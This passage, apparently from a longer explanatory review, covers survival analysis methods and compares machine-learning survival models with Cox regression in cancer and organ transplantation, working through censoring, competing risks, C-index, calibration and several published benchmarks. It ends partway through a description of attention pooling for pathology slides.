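# Machine-learning survival models in oncology and transplantation, and what post-hoc explanations of them can support

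## What survival data are and what a survival model predicts

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as death, the return of a cancer or the failure of a transplanted organ. A survival model uses what clinicians know about a patient now to predict how likely the event is by each later date. For about fifty years, most medical researchers have built these models with a kind of regression called the Cox model. Many now use machine learning instead, which can capture more complicated patterns but rarely produces a formula short enough to check by hand. Researchers have therefore developed separate methods to explain what these models compute.

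Survival predictions can help patients and doctors make treatment decisions. After surgery to remove a breast tumour, for example, a patient and her oncologist must decide whether to add chemotherapy. The drugs are harmful, so the choice depends on how likely the cancer is to come back. In *Assessing performance and clinical usefulness in prediction models with survival outcomes*, McLernon, Giardiello and colleagues (2022) place the reasonable threshold for giving chemotherapy at a five-year risk of recurrence or death somewhere between 14% and 23%.

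The other decision is whether a transplant team should accept a kidney offered from a deceased donor. A patient who receives a poor kidney may be back on dialysis within a few years, but declining it means the patient goes on waiting. American clinicians have a formula, the Kidney Donor Risk Index, that uses 13 facts about the donor to calculate a relative risk of graft (transplanted organ) failure. *An external validation of the Kidney Donor Risk Index in the UK* (Riley, Tam and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 20,035 recipients.

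Both decisions require the probability of an outcome by a given date. A researcher could estimate a five-year probability by counting outcomes if every past patient had been followed for five years, but few datasets are that complete.

### Censoring and the Kaplan-Meier curve

McLernon and colleagues tested their breast cancer model on 686 German women. Within five years, 285 of them had a recurrence or died. Another 280 had less than five years of follow-up and no event during it. Statisticians call this right censoring, or just censoring, because the true event time lies to the right of the last contact on a time axis.

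Handling this carelessly leads to errors, which the table illustrates with five invented patients who had the same cancer and the same operation. The last two columns are used later.

| Patient | Last known month | Status at that month | Cancer in lymph nodes | Predicted 3-year risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Died | Yes | 70% |
| B | 12 | Alive, moved away | No | 35% |
| C | 20 | Died | No | 45% |
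| D | 30 | Alive, study closed | Yes | 55% |
| E | 48 | Alive, study closed | No | 30% |

Dropping B and D, whose status at month 36 is unknown, underestimates the share of such patients alive at that point. It leaves one survivor out of three, or 33%, because it keeps every patient who dies early but removes those who were still alive when an equally short follow-up ended. *Analysis of survival outcomes in haematopoietic cell transplant studies* (de Wreede, Schetelig and Putter, 2022) shows the same error in 600 leukaemia patients after stem-cell transplantation, where it makes death look more common than it was. Counting B and D as survivors gives three out of five, or 60%, which is too high because B could have died in the remaining 24 months and D in the remaining six.

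The Kaplan-Meier method counts each patient for as long as they are followed. At each time when a death occurs, the analyst multiplies the survival estimate by 1 − d/n, where d is the number of deaths at that time and n is the number of patients under observation just before it. At month 6, one of five patients dies, and the estimate falls to 4/5 = 0.80. B leaves at month 12, which reduces the number under observation to three but doesn't change the estimate. At month 20, one of those three dies, and the estimate falls to 0.80 × 2/3 = 0.53. Nobody else dies, so the estimate at month 36 is still 53%.

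Another way to calculate the same curve is to divide the share of each patient who leaves equally among those who remain. When B leaves, C, D and E each receive a third of B's share, so each now counts as 1⅓ patients. C's death then removes 1⅓ of the original five, and the curve drops by 0.27, from 0.80 to 0.53. When D leaves at month 30, D's share passes to E.

All of this assumes that the patients who stay represent those who leave. That is probably safe if B moved for a new job, but not if B moved to a hospice near a daughter's home. *Position* (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three cases. Censoring is random if leaving is unrelated to the event, independent if the two are unrelated among patients who share the recorded variables, such as tumour grade, and dependent if they are related even among those patients. An analyst cannot in general tell from the data which case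 holds, because that would require knowing the outcomes that nobody observed.

### Hazards and the Cox model

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates it for a whole group. To relate it to the characteristics of one patient, most models work with the hazard h(t), the rate at which the event occurs at time t among patients who have not yet had it. Formally, h(t) is the probability of an event between t and t + Δt, given none before t, divided by Δt as Δt shrinks towards zero. Summed over time (as an integral from 0 to t) it gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the two descriptions are tied by

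S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

With a constant hazard of 0.10 per year, the cumulative hazard H(5) is 0.5 and five-year survival is exp(−0.5), or 61%. Survival is higher than 50% because each year's deaths come from a group that earlier deaths have made smaller. Real hazards are rarely constant. After a stem-cell transplant, for example, the hazard of death is high at first because the treatment is dangerous.

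The Cox model gives each patient a hazard of the form

h(t|x) = h₀(t) exp(βx).

Here x stands for the patient's variables and β for their coefficients. With several variables, βx is the sum of each variable multiplied by its coefficient. The baseline hazard h₀(t) is the hazard of a reference patient with x = 0, and it can rise and fall over time in any way. A one-unit increase in a variable multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every time, exp(β), which is called the hazard ratio.

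David Cox found a way to estimate β without knowing h₀(t). For each death, his method uses the probability that this particular patient died, given that one of the patients then at risk did. Under the model, this probability is the patient's factor exp(βx) divided by the sum of the factors of everyone at risk. The baseline hazard cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

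In the table, let x be 1 for cancer in the lymph nodes and 0 otherwise, and write θ for exp(β). At month 6 all five patients are at risk, two with factor θ and three with factor 1. A, who has factor θ, dies, which gives the fraction θ/(2θ + 3). At month 20 only C, D and E are still at risk, and C, who has factor 1, dies, which gives 1/(θ + 2). The partial likelihood is the product of these two fractions. It is largest at θ = √3, so the estimated hazard ratio for cancer in the lymph nodes is about 1.73. Two deaths are too few to be evidence about lymph nodes, but the calculation is the same with thousands. Censored patients also affect the estimate, because each is counted in the denominator for every death that occurs while they are at risk.

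The price of the cancellation is that the fitted model ranks patients without giving anyone a probability. For that, someone has to go back and estimate the baseline hazard, or equivalently the baseline survival S₀(t), and then compute

S(t|x) = S₀(t)^exp(βx).

McLernon and colleagues fitted such a model to 2,982 women from Rotterdam, using tumour size, number of affected lymph nodes and tumour grade. The baseline survival at five years is 0.802, so a woman in the reference group (a tumour of at most 20 mm, no affected nodes, grade 1 or 2) has a five-year risk of 19.8%. For a woman with a tumour of 21 to 50 mm, more than three affected nodes and grade 3, the coefficients are 0.383, 1.063 and 0.375, which add up to 1.821. Her hazard is exp(1.821), or 6.18, times the reference woman's, but her five-year risk is 1 − 0.802^6.18, or 74%, which is less than four times as high.

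A hazard ratio alone therefore gives little information about how much a patient stands to gain or lose. De Wreede and colleagues hold the ratio between two treatments at 1.55 and change only the baseline hazard. Four-year survival is 88% with one treatment and 82% with the other when the baseline hazard is low, and 29% and 15% when it is high.

Many Cox models, including the Kidney Donor Risk Index, are nevertheless published without their baseline survival. Riley and colleagues had to estimate the index's missing values from the same UK patients they were testing it on, and they warn that this makes its calibration look better than it is. Strictly speaking, they externally validated only the relative part of the index.

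The assumption of a constant hazard ratio can fail in transplantation. Compared with chemotherapy, a stem-cell transplant raises the hazard of death in the first months and may lower it later by preventing relapse. A single hazard ratio averages the two periods, so it depends on the length of follow-up. *Comparison of outcomes after living and deceased donor kidney transplantation*, a UK cohort study, avoids hazard ratios partly because a significant proportion of graft failures occur early, after which the failure rate is low and steady.

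### Competing events and informative censoring

A competing event is one that makes the event of interest impossible. For graft failure, death with a working graft is a competing event. Among the 20,035 UK kidney recipients, 3,579 lost their graft during follow-up and 2,732 died with it still working.

Treating those deaths as censoring overestimates the probability of graft failure. Suppose the five rows of the table describe kidney recipients, that A and C had graft failures, and that B died with a working graft at month 12 instead of moving away. If B is censored, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of graft failure by month 36 is still 47%, but this assumes that B's kidney could still fail, with the same risk as those of C, D and E. The correct calculation gives B no further risk of graft failure. One fifth of the patients lose the graft at month 6. After B's death, three fifths are alive with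 a working graft, and a third of those, another fifth of the original group, lose it at month 20. The probability of graft failure by month 36 is therefore 40%. Statisticians call this quantity the cumulative incidence and the general method the Aalen-Johansen estimator.

The size of the error depends on how common the competing event is. *Overestimation of the probability of death on peritoneal dialysis* gives an extreme case. Patients leave this form of home dialysis by dying, moving to haemodialysis or receiving a transplant. When each exit was analysed with the other two censored, the Kaplan-Meier estimates at five years were 50% for death, 59% for haemodialysis and 39% for transplant. These add up to 148%, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. The competing-risks estimates were 30%, 32% and 26%, which add up to 100% when combined with the 12% of patients still on the treatment.

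In kidney transplantation, censoring at death causes a smaller error. Coemans, Verbeke and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of the Competing Risk of Recipient Death on the Risk Estimation*, found that it overstated the risk of graft failure by 1.9% to 9.8% in relative terms for recipients aged 54 with kidneys from 70-year-old donors. Riley and colleagues found almost no difference at one year and a slight one at five, and suggest that too few recipients had died with a working graft for censoring to matter much. The original index used a combined outcome of death or graft failure, which is easy to compute but doesn't answer the transplant team's question.

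Waiting lists raise a related difficulty. To decide who should get the next liver, it helps to know how likely each patient is to die soon without a transplant. But many patients get a transplant, which ends their follow-up as untransplanted patients. Of the 8,567 adults with chronic liver disease who joined the list in Italy between 2012 and 2018, 76% received a liver. *Liver Transplantation for T2 Hepatocellular Carcinoma during the COVID-19 Pandemic* points out that under MELD, a score based on blood tests that sets priority on the list, the patients most likely to die are also generally those transplanted fastest. This is called informative censoring, because the reason patients leave the list is related to the outcome being studied. An analysis that ignores it treats the healthier patients who remain as representative of the sicker ones who left, and so underestimates the risk of waiting.

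The usual remedy is inverse probability of censoring weighting, which *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* uses to re-estimate MELD. The analyst models each patient's chance of leaving the list, then gives extra weight to those who stayed when most similar patients left. The method works only if the recorded variables capture everything that affects both leaving and dying, an assumption that *Comparing dialysis centre mortality outcomes across Australia and New Zealand* states for kidney patients. A surgeon's unrecorded impression that someone looks frail would violate that assumption. The UK liver score is subject to the same bias.

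Whether a transplant counts as censoring or as a competing event depends on the question. If a hospital wants to know how many listed patients will die before receiving an organ, a transplant is a competing event. Sapir‐Pichhadze, Pintilie and colleagues describe it that way for kidney candidates in *Survival Analysis in the Presence of Competing Risks*.

### The landmark: when the prediction is made

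Every prediction has a starting time, called the landmark, which was the day of surgery in the cancer example. On that day, a patient had a 0.80 chance of surviving to month 12 and a 0.53 chance of surviving to month 36. For a patient still alive at month 12, the chance of reaching month 36 is higher, at 0.53/0.80, or 66%, because the patient has already survived the first 12 months.

The landmark also limits a model to information available by that time. De Wreede and colleagues show how ignoring this limit can distort the estimated effect of relapse after a stem-cell transplant. If an analyst labels patients from day one as "relapsed" or "never relapsed", the hazard ratio for death is 1.08, which wrongly suggests that relapse hardly matters. These labels depend on what happens later. Patients must survive until they relapse to enter the relapse group, and this guaranteed survival time lowers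 the group's apparent death rate (immortal time bias). When the researchers instead set a landmark at 12 months, kept only the patients alive at that point and grouped them by whether they had already relapsed, the hazard ratio was 3.93.

For an offered kidney, the landmark is the time of the offer. An index that includes donor kidney biopsy findings has ranked outcomes better than the Kidney Donor Risk Index, but Riley and colleagues note that a UK team may not have the biopsy result when it has to respond to the offer.

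### Measuring how good a prediction is

The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs in which the patient given the higher risk has the event first. A pair is comparable if we know which patient had the event first. In the table, A died before anyone else's follow-up ended, so A forms a comparable pair with each of the other four patients. C died while D and E were under observation, which gives two more pairs. B and C are not comparable because we don't know whether B died before C. The predicted risks order five of the six pairs correctly. The error is that D was given a higher risk (55%) than C (45%), although C died first. The C-index is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, compared with an expected 0.5 for random guessing.

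Halving every predicted risk leaves the order unchanged, so the C-index is still 0.83, although patient A's risk has gone from 70% to 35%. *The C-index illusion* (da Silva and Alvares, 2026) states the general rule that no change that preserves the order of the risks can affect the index, so a model can rank patients almost perfectly while its probabilities are systematically wrong.

Halving the predictions destroys their calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed event rates. The five original predictions average 47%, which matches the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the three-year risk, but the halved predictions average 23.5%. Comparing averages is a weak test because overestimates at one end of the range can cancel underestimates at the other. A curve of observed against predicted risk across the whole range is a better check. For one-year graft failure,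 Riley and colleagues found good agreement up to a predicted risk of 10%. Above that, in the 5.5% of recipients for whom the warning mattered most, the predictions were too low.

The Brier score is sensitive to both ranking and calibration. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk at a chosen time and the outcome, coded 1 for an event and 0 for none, and lower is better. Patients censored before that time have no known outcome, so their weight passes to others, as in the Kaplan-Meier sum. A counts once, C counts 1⅓ times, and E, who receives weight from both B and D, counts 2⅔ times. The score for the original predictions is (1 × 0.30² + 1⅓ × 0.55² + 2⅔ × 0.30²)/5, or 0.147.

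| Predictions for the five patients | C-index | Average predicted risk | Brier score at 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.83 | 47% | 0.147 |
| All halved | 0.83 | 23.5% | 0.257 |
| 47% for everyone | 0.50 | 47% | 0.249 |

The halved predictions have a worse Brier score than giving every patient the same prediction. Researchers who report only the C-index would miss this. Lillelund and colleagues reviewed 92 survival papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit their stated aims. One of their examples is a model for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia whose developers wanted to predict survival times but reported only a C-index.

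A model can also pass these tests and still not help with the treatment decision. In the German women, the breast cancer model of McLernon and colleagues had a C-index of 0.65 and predicted an average risk of 49%, close to the observed 51%. But when the researchers weighed correctly treated patients against needlessly treated ones, using the model was about as good as giving chemotherapy to everybody, because the model put every woman in the group to treat. All of them had affected lymph nodes, and the formula gives a patient with one to three affected nodes and nothing else unfavourable a predicted risk of 27%, above the highest threshold of 23%.

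None of these measures shows why a model gave one patient a particular prediction. A post-hoc explanation describes a finished model's output and is computed from outside the model. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to separate methods such as SHAP and LIME from models that are interpretable by design. A post-hoc explanation usually takes a patient's predicted risk or survival curve as given and reports how much each input variable contributed to it.

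## Machine-learning survival models for tabular data, and how they compare with Cox regression

A Cox model multiplies the hazard by the same factor for each extra year of donor age, whether the donor was 30 or 70, unless the analyst specifies a curve in advance. It also gives donor age the same effect in every recipient unless the analyst adds a term for a particular combination, such as an old donor and a diabetic recipient. Machine-learning models can learn such curves and combinations from the data. Of the four designs in wide use for tabular data (one row per patient, one column per variable), random survival forests and DeepHit also drop the Cox assumption that hazard ratios stay constant over time, while Cox-type boosting and DeepSurv keep it.

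### Random survival forests

A survival tree sorts patients into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. A random survival forest averages many of these trees. *Random survival forests* (Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method. The algorithm grows each tree on a random sample of the patients, drawn with replacement, which leaves out 37% of them on average. At each branching point it considers only a few randomly chosen variables. This makes the trees differ, so some of their errors cancel in the average.

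The algorithm chooses the split that best separates patients by survival from the candidate variables. Separation is usually measured with the log-rank statistic, which compares the deaths on one side of the split with the number expected if both sides had the same risk. Of the five invented patients, A died at month 6 and C at month 20, while follow-up of B, D and E ended without a death at months 12, 30 and 48. A and D had cancer in the lymph nodes, so a split on that variable groups them together. They are two of the five patients at risk at month 6, and D is one of three at month 20, so the expected number of deaths in their group is 2/5 + 1/3, or 0.73. One death occurred, and dividing the difference between observed and expected deaths by its standard deviation gives a score of 0.39. A variable that grouped A and C together would score 1.86, because two deaths occurred where 0.73 were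 expected, so the algorithm would choose that variable instead.

Splitting stops when a further split would leave a group with too few deaths. Each final group, or leaf, gets its own cumulative hazard from the Nelson-Aalen estimator, which adds d/n at each death time (d deaths among n patients at risk). After a split on lymph nodes, the leaf with A and D has a cumulative hazard of 1/2 from month 6 onwards. The leaf with B, C and E stays at zero until month 20, when C dies with C and E the only patients still at risk, and the cumulative hazard rises to 1/2. The two curves need not stay in a constant ratio. Censored patients count in n until they leave, both in the leaf and in the log-rank statistic.

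To predict for a new patient, the forest follows the patient down each of its B trees to a leaf and averages the results:

H(t|x) = [H₁(t|x) + … + H_B(t|x)] / B.

Langbein and colleagues simulated data for 3,000 patients in which a treatment lowers the hazard at first and raises it later, as an effective but highly invasive therapy might. A random survival forest recovered this reversal, but a Cox model did not.

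Ishwaran and colleagues tested their forests on 11 datasets, and forests with log-rank splits had the lowest error in nearly all of them. When they added 10, 50 and then 100 columns of random numbers to a breast cancer dataset, the Cox model got steadily worse, while the forests performed about as well as before. They measured error only with the C-index.

### Boosting and DeepSurv

The next two designs keep the Cox formula and replace βx with a more flexible score f(x), so that the hazard is h₀(t) exp(f(x)). Both choose f to minimise the negative logarithm of the Cox partial likelihood:

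−Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − log Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ))].

The outer sum runs over the patients who had the event, and the inner sum runs over everyone still at risk at the time of each event. As in Cox regression, censored patients appear only in the inner sum.

Gradient boosting builds f out of small trees, added one at a time. Every patient starts with a score of zero. The algorithm then calculates how each score should change to reduce the loss. This change is 1 if the patient died (0 otherwise), minus the patient's share of the total risk at each death up to the end of their own follow-up. At first the shares are equal, at 1/5 for the death at month 6 and 1/3 for the death at month 20. A gets 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 and C gets 1 − 1/5 − 1/3 = 0.47. B, who left after the first death, gets −0.20. D and E, who were still being followed after both deaths, get −0.53 and so count as stronger evidence of low risk. The algorithm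 fits a small tree to these five numbers, adds a fraction of its output to the scores, and repeats the calculation with the new scores.

*DeepSurv* (Katzman, Shaham and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a neural network, which passes the patient's variables through several layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to them. The last layer produces a single number, f(x). Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the partial-likelihood loss plus a penalty on large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit noise.

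Since f(x) does not depend on time, the hazard ratio between two patients is constant, as in Cox regression. Analysts must still estimate the baseline hazard separately, usually with the Breslow estimator, which adds 1/Σⱼ exp(f(xⱼ)) to the cumulative baseline hazard at each death.

Katzman and colleagues compared their neural network, DeepSurv, with the Cox model in two simulations. When the logarithm of the risk was a weighted sum of two variables, the Cox model and DeepSurv had almost the same C-index (0.779 and 0.778). When the logarithm of the risk followed a bell-shaped curve, the Cox model did no better than chance (0.487) and DeepSurv reached 0.652. DeepSurv's gains were much smaller on real breast cancer data. It scored 0.654 against the Cox model's 0.632 on METABRIC, a collection of breast cancer cases with genetic data, and 0.676 against 0.659 on the Rotterdam and German patients.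 The random survival forest scored lower than the Cox model on both.

### DeepHit

DeepHit divides follow-up into intervals and outputs the probability that the event falls in each. *DeepHit* (Lee, Zame and colleagues, 2018) used 30-day intervals. A final softmax step makes all the outputs positive and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose the intervals are years and the outputs for one patient are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 for the first three years and 0.45 for all later years combined. The three-year risk is 55%. The yearly hazards are 0.30, then 0.15/0.70 = 0.21, then 0.10/0.55 = 0.18. Another patient's hazards could rise over the same period, because the network has no baseline curve that all patients must share.

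One part of the loss is lower when the predicted probabilities are more accurate. A patient who died contributes −log of the probability predicted for the interval of death, which for a first-year death is −log 0.30, or 1.20. A patient censored at the end of the first year contributes −log of the probability that the event comes later, here −log 0.70, or 0.36. With competing events, the network has a separate output for each combination of event and interval, so it can predict deaths from breast cancer and heart disease together. Lee and colleagues assume that censoring occurs completely at random, which is not true of waiting lists.

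The other part of the loss concerns the order of patients' predicted risks. For each pair in which one patient died while the other was still under observation, the penalty is larger if the patient who died had the lower predicted risk at that time. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) explains that the developers added this term because ranking measures are popular. The penalty keeps shrinking as the gap in risk widens, even when the order is already right, so it can push probabilities further apart than the event rates justify. A single-event version, described in *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression* (2019), lets the analyst set the weight of each part.

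Lee and colleagues tested DeepHit on data that included 60,400 American heart transplant recipients and 1,981 breast cancer patients, and reported large, significant improvements over earlier methods. They measured performance with a time-dependent form of the C-index, which is close to what the ranking part of DeepHit's loss optimises.

### Comparisons across many datasets

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose the datasets and tune the competing methods themselves, so a comparison by people with no new model to promote is stronger evidence. In *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) compared 19 methods on 34 public datasets, each with at least 100 events and fewer variables than patients. They invited the software's developers to comment on the settings. They ran the comparison twice, tuning the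 models once for the C-index and once for the integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over follow-up.

No method significantly outperformed the Cox model on either measure. On the integrated Brier score, only two methods ranked above it, and they were a random survival forest that splits on combinations of variables and a form of boosting called CoxBoost. The Cox version of the boosting program XGBoost ranked significantly below it, but XGBoost had failed to run in many cases, and the researchers then used the Kaplan-Meier curve in place of its predictions. Burk and colleagues recommend starting with the simpler models and checking whether more complex ones are worth using. They left out DeepSurv and DeepHit because they could not find stable implementations.

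Alberge, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) include such networks in *SurvICL*, which covers 103 datasets from medicine, genomics, economics and engineering. No boosted trees or deep survival networks outperformed the Cox model on datasets with fewer than 1,000 cases, and clinical researchers often have only a few hundred patients. On larger datasets, a boosting method called SurvivalBoost had the best integrated Brier scores, beating its competitors in 86.9% of pairwise comparisons. These results would be expected if flexible models need many events to distinguish a real curve from chance variation.

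*SurvICL* introduces a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of artificial datasets. A user gives it a new dataset along with the patient of interest, and it outputs a prediction without further fitting. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) adapts general-purpose models of this kind by treating survival prediction as classification over a series of time intervals. *SurvPFN* (2026) trains one on simulated survival data that includes censoring.

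Alberge and colleagues also simulate censored datasets, but they use each artificial patient's true event time, which is known from the simulation. Their network learns to predict these times from the censored records alone, so the loss needs no correction for censoring. On 63 datasets kept out of all design decisions, the model won 82.9% of comparisons on the integrated Brier score, significantly more than the second-placed Cox model (71.3%). Earlier foundation models had all ranked below the Cox model. On the small datasets alone, the new model's lead (84.9% against 77.2%) was not statistically significant. The new model does not yet handle competing events, which limits its use for graft failure.

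Some developers fit a conventional survival model on top of a foundation model's internal representation of each patient. *Adaptation Interfaces for In-Context Tabular Foundation Models in Time-to-Event Prediction* (2026) compares the options on 74 datasets. Using the foundation model without fitting worked best on small datasets, but the fitted versions overtook it as the number of patients grew.

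### Kidney transplantation

Kidney transplantation has enough studies to examine separately from general benchmarks, which mix very different problems. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* (Gogna, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 217 reports on regression models, machine-learning models and single markers. Of these, 145 dealt with delayed graft function, which usually means that the recipient needs dialysis in the first week, and 91 with graft survival (19 covered both). Many give the AUC, the counterpart of the C-index for yes-or-no outcomes. The AUC is the share of pairs, one patient with the outcome and one without, in which the patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk.

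In 28 comparisons, researchers had tested machine learning and regression on the same patients. The median difference in AUC or C-index was 0.01 in favour of machine learning, and the middle half of the differences ranged from −0.02 to 0.03. Machine learning was ahead by more than 0.02 in 11 comparisons and regression in 7, and the two were within 0.02 in the other 10. Where a study had tried several kinds of machine learning, Gogna and colleagues averaged their results. Choosing the best kind after seeing the results would have added 0.03 on average, three times the median difference.

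Every difference larger than 0.1, in either direction, came from a cohort of at most 2,030 recipients. The largest was 0.20 in favour of machine learning, among 378 recipients. In the four comparisons with more than 100,000 recipients and a regression fitted to the same cohort, the differences were between −0.001 and 0.004. Machine learning may have shown no gain there because the variables in transplant registries have few strong nonlinear effects or interactions that regression misses. A lack of data is an unlikely explanation in cohorts this large.

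Gogna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the evidence does not show that either approach is better. They did not pool the 28 differences, because the comparisons vary in outcome, measure, predictors, tuning and type of validation, and an average over them would not estimate any single quantity. Few studies reported how uncertain their difference was, and only seven tested it statistically. A median near zero is also consistent with real gains in some settings and real losses in others. They argue that a fair test would give both approaches the same predictors, outcome and time horizon, tune both with equal care, and evaluate both in an independent cohort. Only three of the 28 comparisons used an external cohort, and the two approaches had different predictors in all three.

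The underlying studies are also weak. Gogna and colleagues applied PROBAST, a standard checklist for prediction studies, to the 212 reports that were not restricted to children, and judged 208 to be at high risk of bias. Among the 156 reports on models with several variables, 104 had too few events for the number of candidate variables, 89 did not correct for the optimism that comes from testing a model on the data used to build it, and only 70 assessed calibration. PROBAST counts a missing calibration check against a study, so a high-risk rating can mean either that a study had a fault or that the researchers didn't check for one. Both regression and machine-learning studies had these problems.

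The review also sorts the results by how independent the test was:

| Where researchers tested the model | Delayed graft function: median AUC (reports) | Graft survival: median AUC or C-index (reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Only on the data used to build it | 0.82 (58) | 0.76 (14) |
| Internal validation, such as a random split | 0.78 (28) | 0.75 (47) |
| Later period or held-out centres | 0.78 (11) | 0.62 (3) |
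| External cohort | 0.72 (22) | 0.73 (13) |

Each row contains different models, so the fall from 0.82 to 0.72 is not simply a loss of performance on external data. In the 12 reports on delayed graft function that tested the same model on its own data and on an external cohort, the median drop was only 0.02. Much of the gap therefore reflects which models researchers chose to test externally. For graft survival, the 0.62 is based on three reports.

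The timing of the prediction matters more than most choices of algorithm. Graft-survival models that predict before or at transplantation had a median of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for those that start from a later landmark. The later models can use early graft function, which is not yet known when a kidney is offered.

Only a few models, all of them regression scores, have enough external validations to pool. The best supported is a 2010 model for delayed graft function by Irish and colleagues, which other groups have tested in 14 cohorts. Its pooled AUC is 0.73, based on the seven cohorts that reported a confidence interval. Its expected AUC in a new cohort is between 0.65 and 0.80. Two competing scores, Chapal and Jeldres, have pooled AUCs of 0.66 and 0.56. No graft-survival model had three external validations with confidence intervals, so Gogna and colleagues did not pool results for any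 of them.

### Heart and liver transplantation

*Survival machine learning methods for mortality prediction after heart transplantation* (Liou, Mostofsky and colleagues, 2025) compared a Cox model with seven alternatives. It used American registry records of 7,160 adults who received transplants after October 2018, when the rules for allocating donor hearts changed. In the tenth of patients held out for testing, the C-index was 0.628 for a random survival forest, 0.627 for a boosted Cox model and 0.585 for ordinary Cox regression.

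The forest's advantage over the Cox model in the test set is uncertain, because only 506 of the 7,160 patients died within a year and the test set therefore contained only about 50 deaths. In repeated cross-validation on the rest of the data, none of the machine-learning methods was significantly better than Cox regression. Two penalised versions of the Cox model, the lasso and the elastic net, were significantly worse in cross-validation, at 0.516 and 0.508, but both scored 0.613 in the test set. That difference of about 0.1 for the same method is more than twice the gap between the forest and the Cox model.

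Liou and colleagues also trained the models on patients transplanted before the rule change and tested them on patients transplanted after it. All the models did worse on the later patients than on patients from the period they were trained on, perhaps because treatment had changed too. The forest's score fell from 0.656 to 0.616 and the Cox model's from 0.610 to 0.573, so the more flexible model lost about as much accuracy as the Cox model.

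In liver transplantation, how well machine learning appears to perform depends heavily on what researchers compare it with. *Artificial Intelligence in Post-Liver Transplantation* (Lulic, Gornik and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that predicted graft survival with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.50 for MELD. MELD is a waiting-list score that was not fitted to predict graft survival, so the comparison shows the benefit of building a model for the task, and a new regression might have shown the same benefit. The same review includes a more solid result for RELAPSE, a score that predicts liver cancer recurrence after transplantation and was developed with random survival forests and other tree-based methods. It had a C-index of 0.81 in the original cohort and AUCs of 0.77 at two years and 0.75 at five in a separate European population.

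Machine learning's advantage tended to be smaller when researchers compared it with Cox regression. Two groups used machine learning to predict which liver cancer patients would drop off the waiting list. According to Borakati, Agilinko and colleagues (2026) in *The applications of artificial intelligence in liver transplantation*, both found that Cox regression performed about as well and preferred it because it was simpler and easier to explain. Of the 196 liver studies in their review, 27 validated a model on an external population.

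### What the C-index misses

Nearly all the transplant results above measure only how well a model ranks patients, so a difference of 0.01 doesn't show whether one approach gives better probabilities. Burk and colleagues measured both, and many machine-learning methods that matched the Cox model on the C-index ranked noticeably worse on the integrated Brier score. XGBoost with the Cox loss did badly on both of their direct tests of calibration. Random survival forests were among the best calibrated on one test but poor on the other. Burk and colleagues call both tests experimental.

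The C-index can also hide differences in timing. A forest predicts a curve for each patient, and ranking patients requires reducing each curve to one number. Ishwaran and colleagues add up the patient's predicted cumulative hazard at the follow-up times of everyone in the dataset, which gives the number of deaths expected if everyone had this patient's hazard. For the two leaves in the earlier example, this is 2.5 deaths with cancer in the lymph nodes and 1.5 without. The forest would rank the first kind of patient as higher risk, although both have the same predicted survival at three years, exp(−0.5), or 61%. Whether that ranking is useful depends on whether the decision is based on survival at one year or at three.

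Such an error occurred when one American centre applied an early score for delayed graft function, published by Irish and colleagues in 2003, to 169 kidney recipients. Gogna and colleagues report that the average predicted risk was 41%, but 25% of the recipients had the complication. The same score had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.76 in other cohorts, which would not have revealed an error that large.

Even a check of overall calibration can miss inaccurate predictions for a subgroup of patients. In a Chinese cohort, the 2010 model was well calibrated overall, but among recipients of kidneys from donors aged five or younger, it predicted delayed graft function in 9%, while 27% had it.

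## Predicting survival from images and clinical text

Transplant registries may hold few patterns that regression misses, but pathology slides, scans and clinical notes contain information that registries don't record. How much this information improves a prediction depends on what the clinician already knows. For a cancer patient, that usually includes the stage (how far the tumour has spread), the grade (how abnormal it looks under a microscope), age and some blood results. The grade comes from a pathologist's reading of the slide, so an image model is useful only if it finds information in the tissue that the pathologist did not.

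### From a pathology slide to a risk score

A pathology slide holds a thin, stained slice of tissue. Scanners record it at about 0.25 micrometres per pixel, so a 20 by 15 mm piece of tissue becomes an image of 80,000 by 60,000 pixels, or 4.8 billion in total. Most image networks take inputs a few hundred pixels wide, so software cuts the image into square patches and discards those that show only blank glass. With patches of 256 by 256 pixels, this slide would give up to 73,000.

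An encoder, a neural network trained in advance, then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its appearance. This training needs no labels. In one common method, the developer makes altered copies of each patch, for example by flipping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to match copies of the same patch. The network can do this only if it gives similar vectors to similar tissue. Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning*, trained an encoder this way on prostate tissue. It reduced the 196,608 colour values of each patch to 128 numbers. Developers call encoders trained on very large slide collections pathology foundation models.

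Each patient now has thousands of vectors but only one outcome, so the model has to pool the vectors into one. Esteva and colleagues took a plain average, which can bury a small aggressive area in a large amount of harmless tissue. Attention pooling, which *ASMIL* (2026) credits to a 2018 paper by Ilse and colleagues, takes a weighted average:

z = a₁h₁ + … + a_K h_K, where aₖ = exp(sₖ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)].

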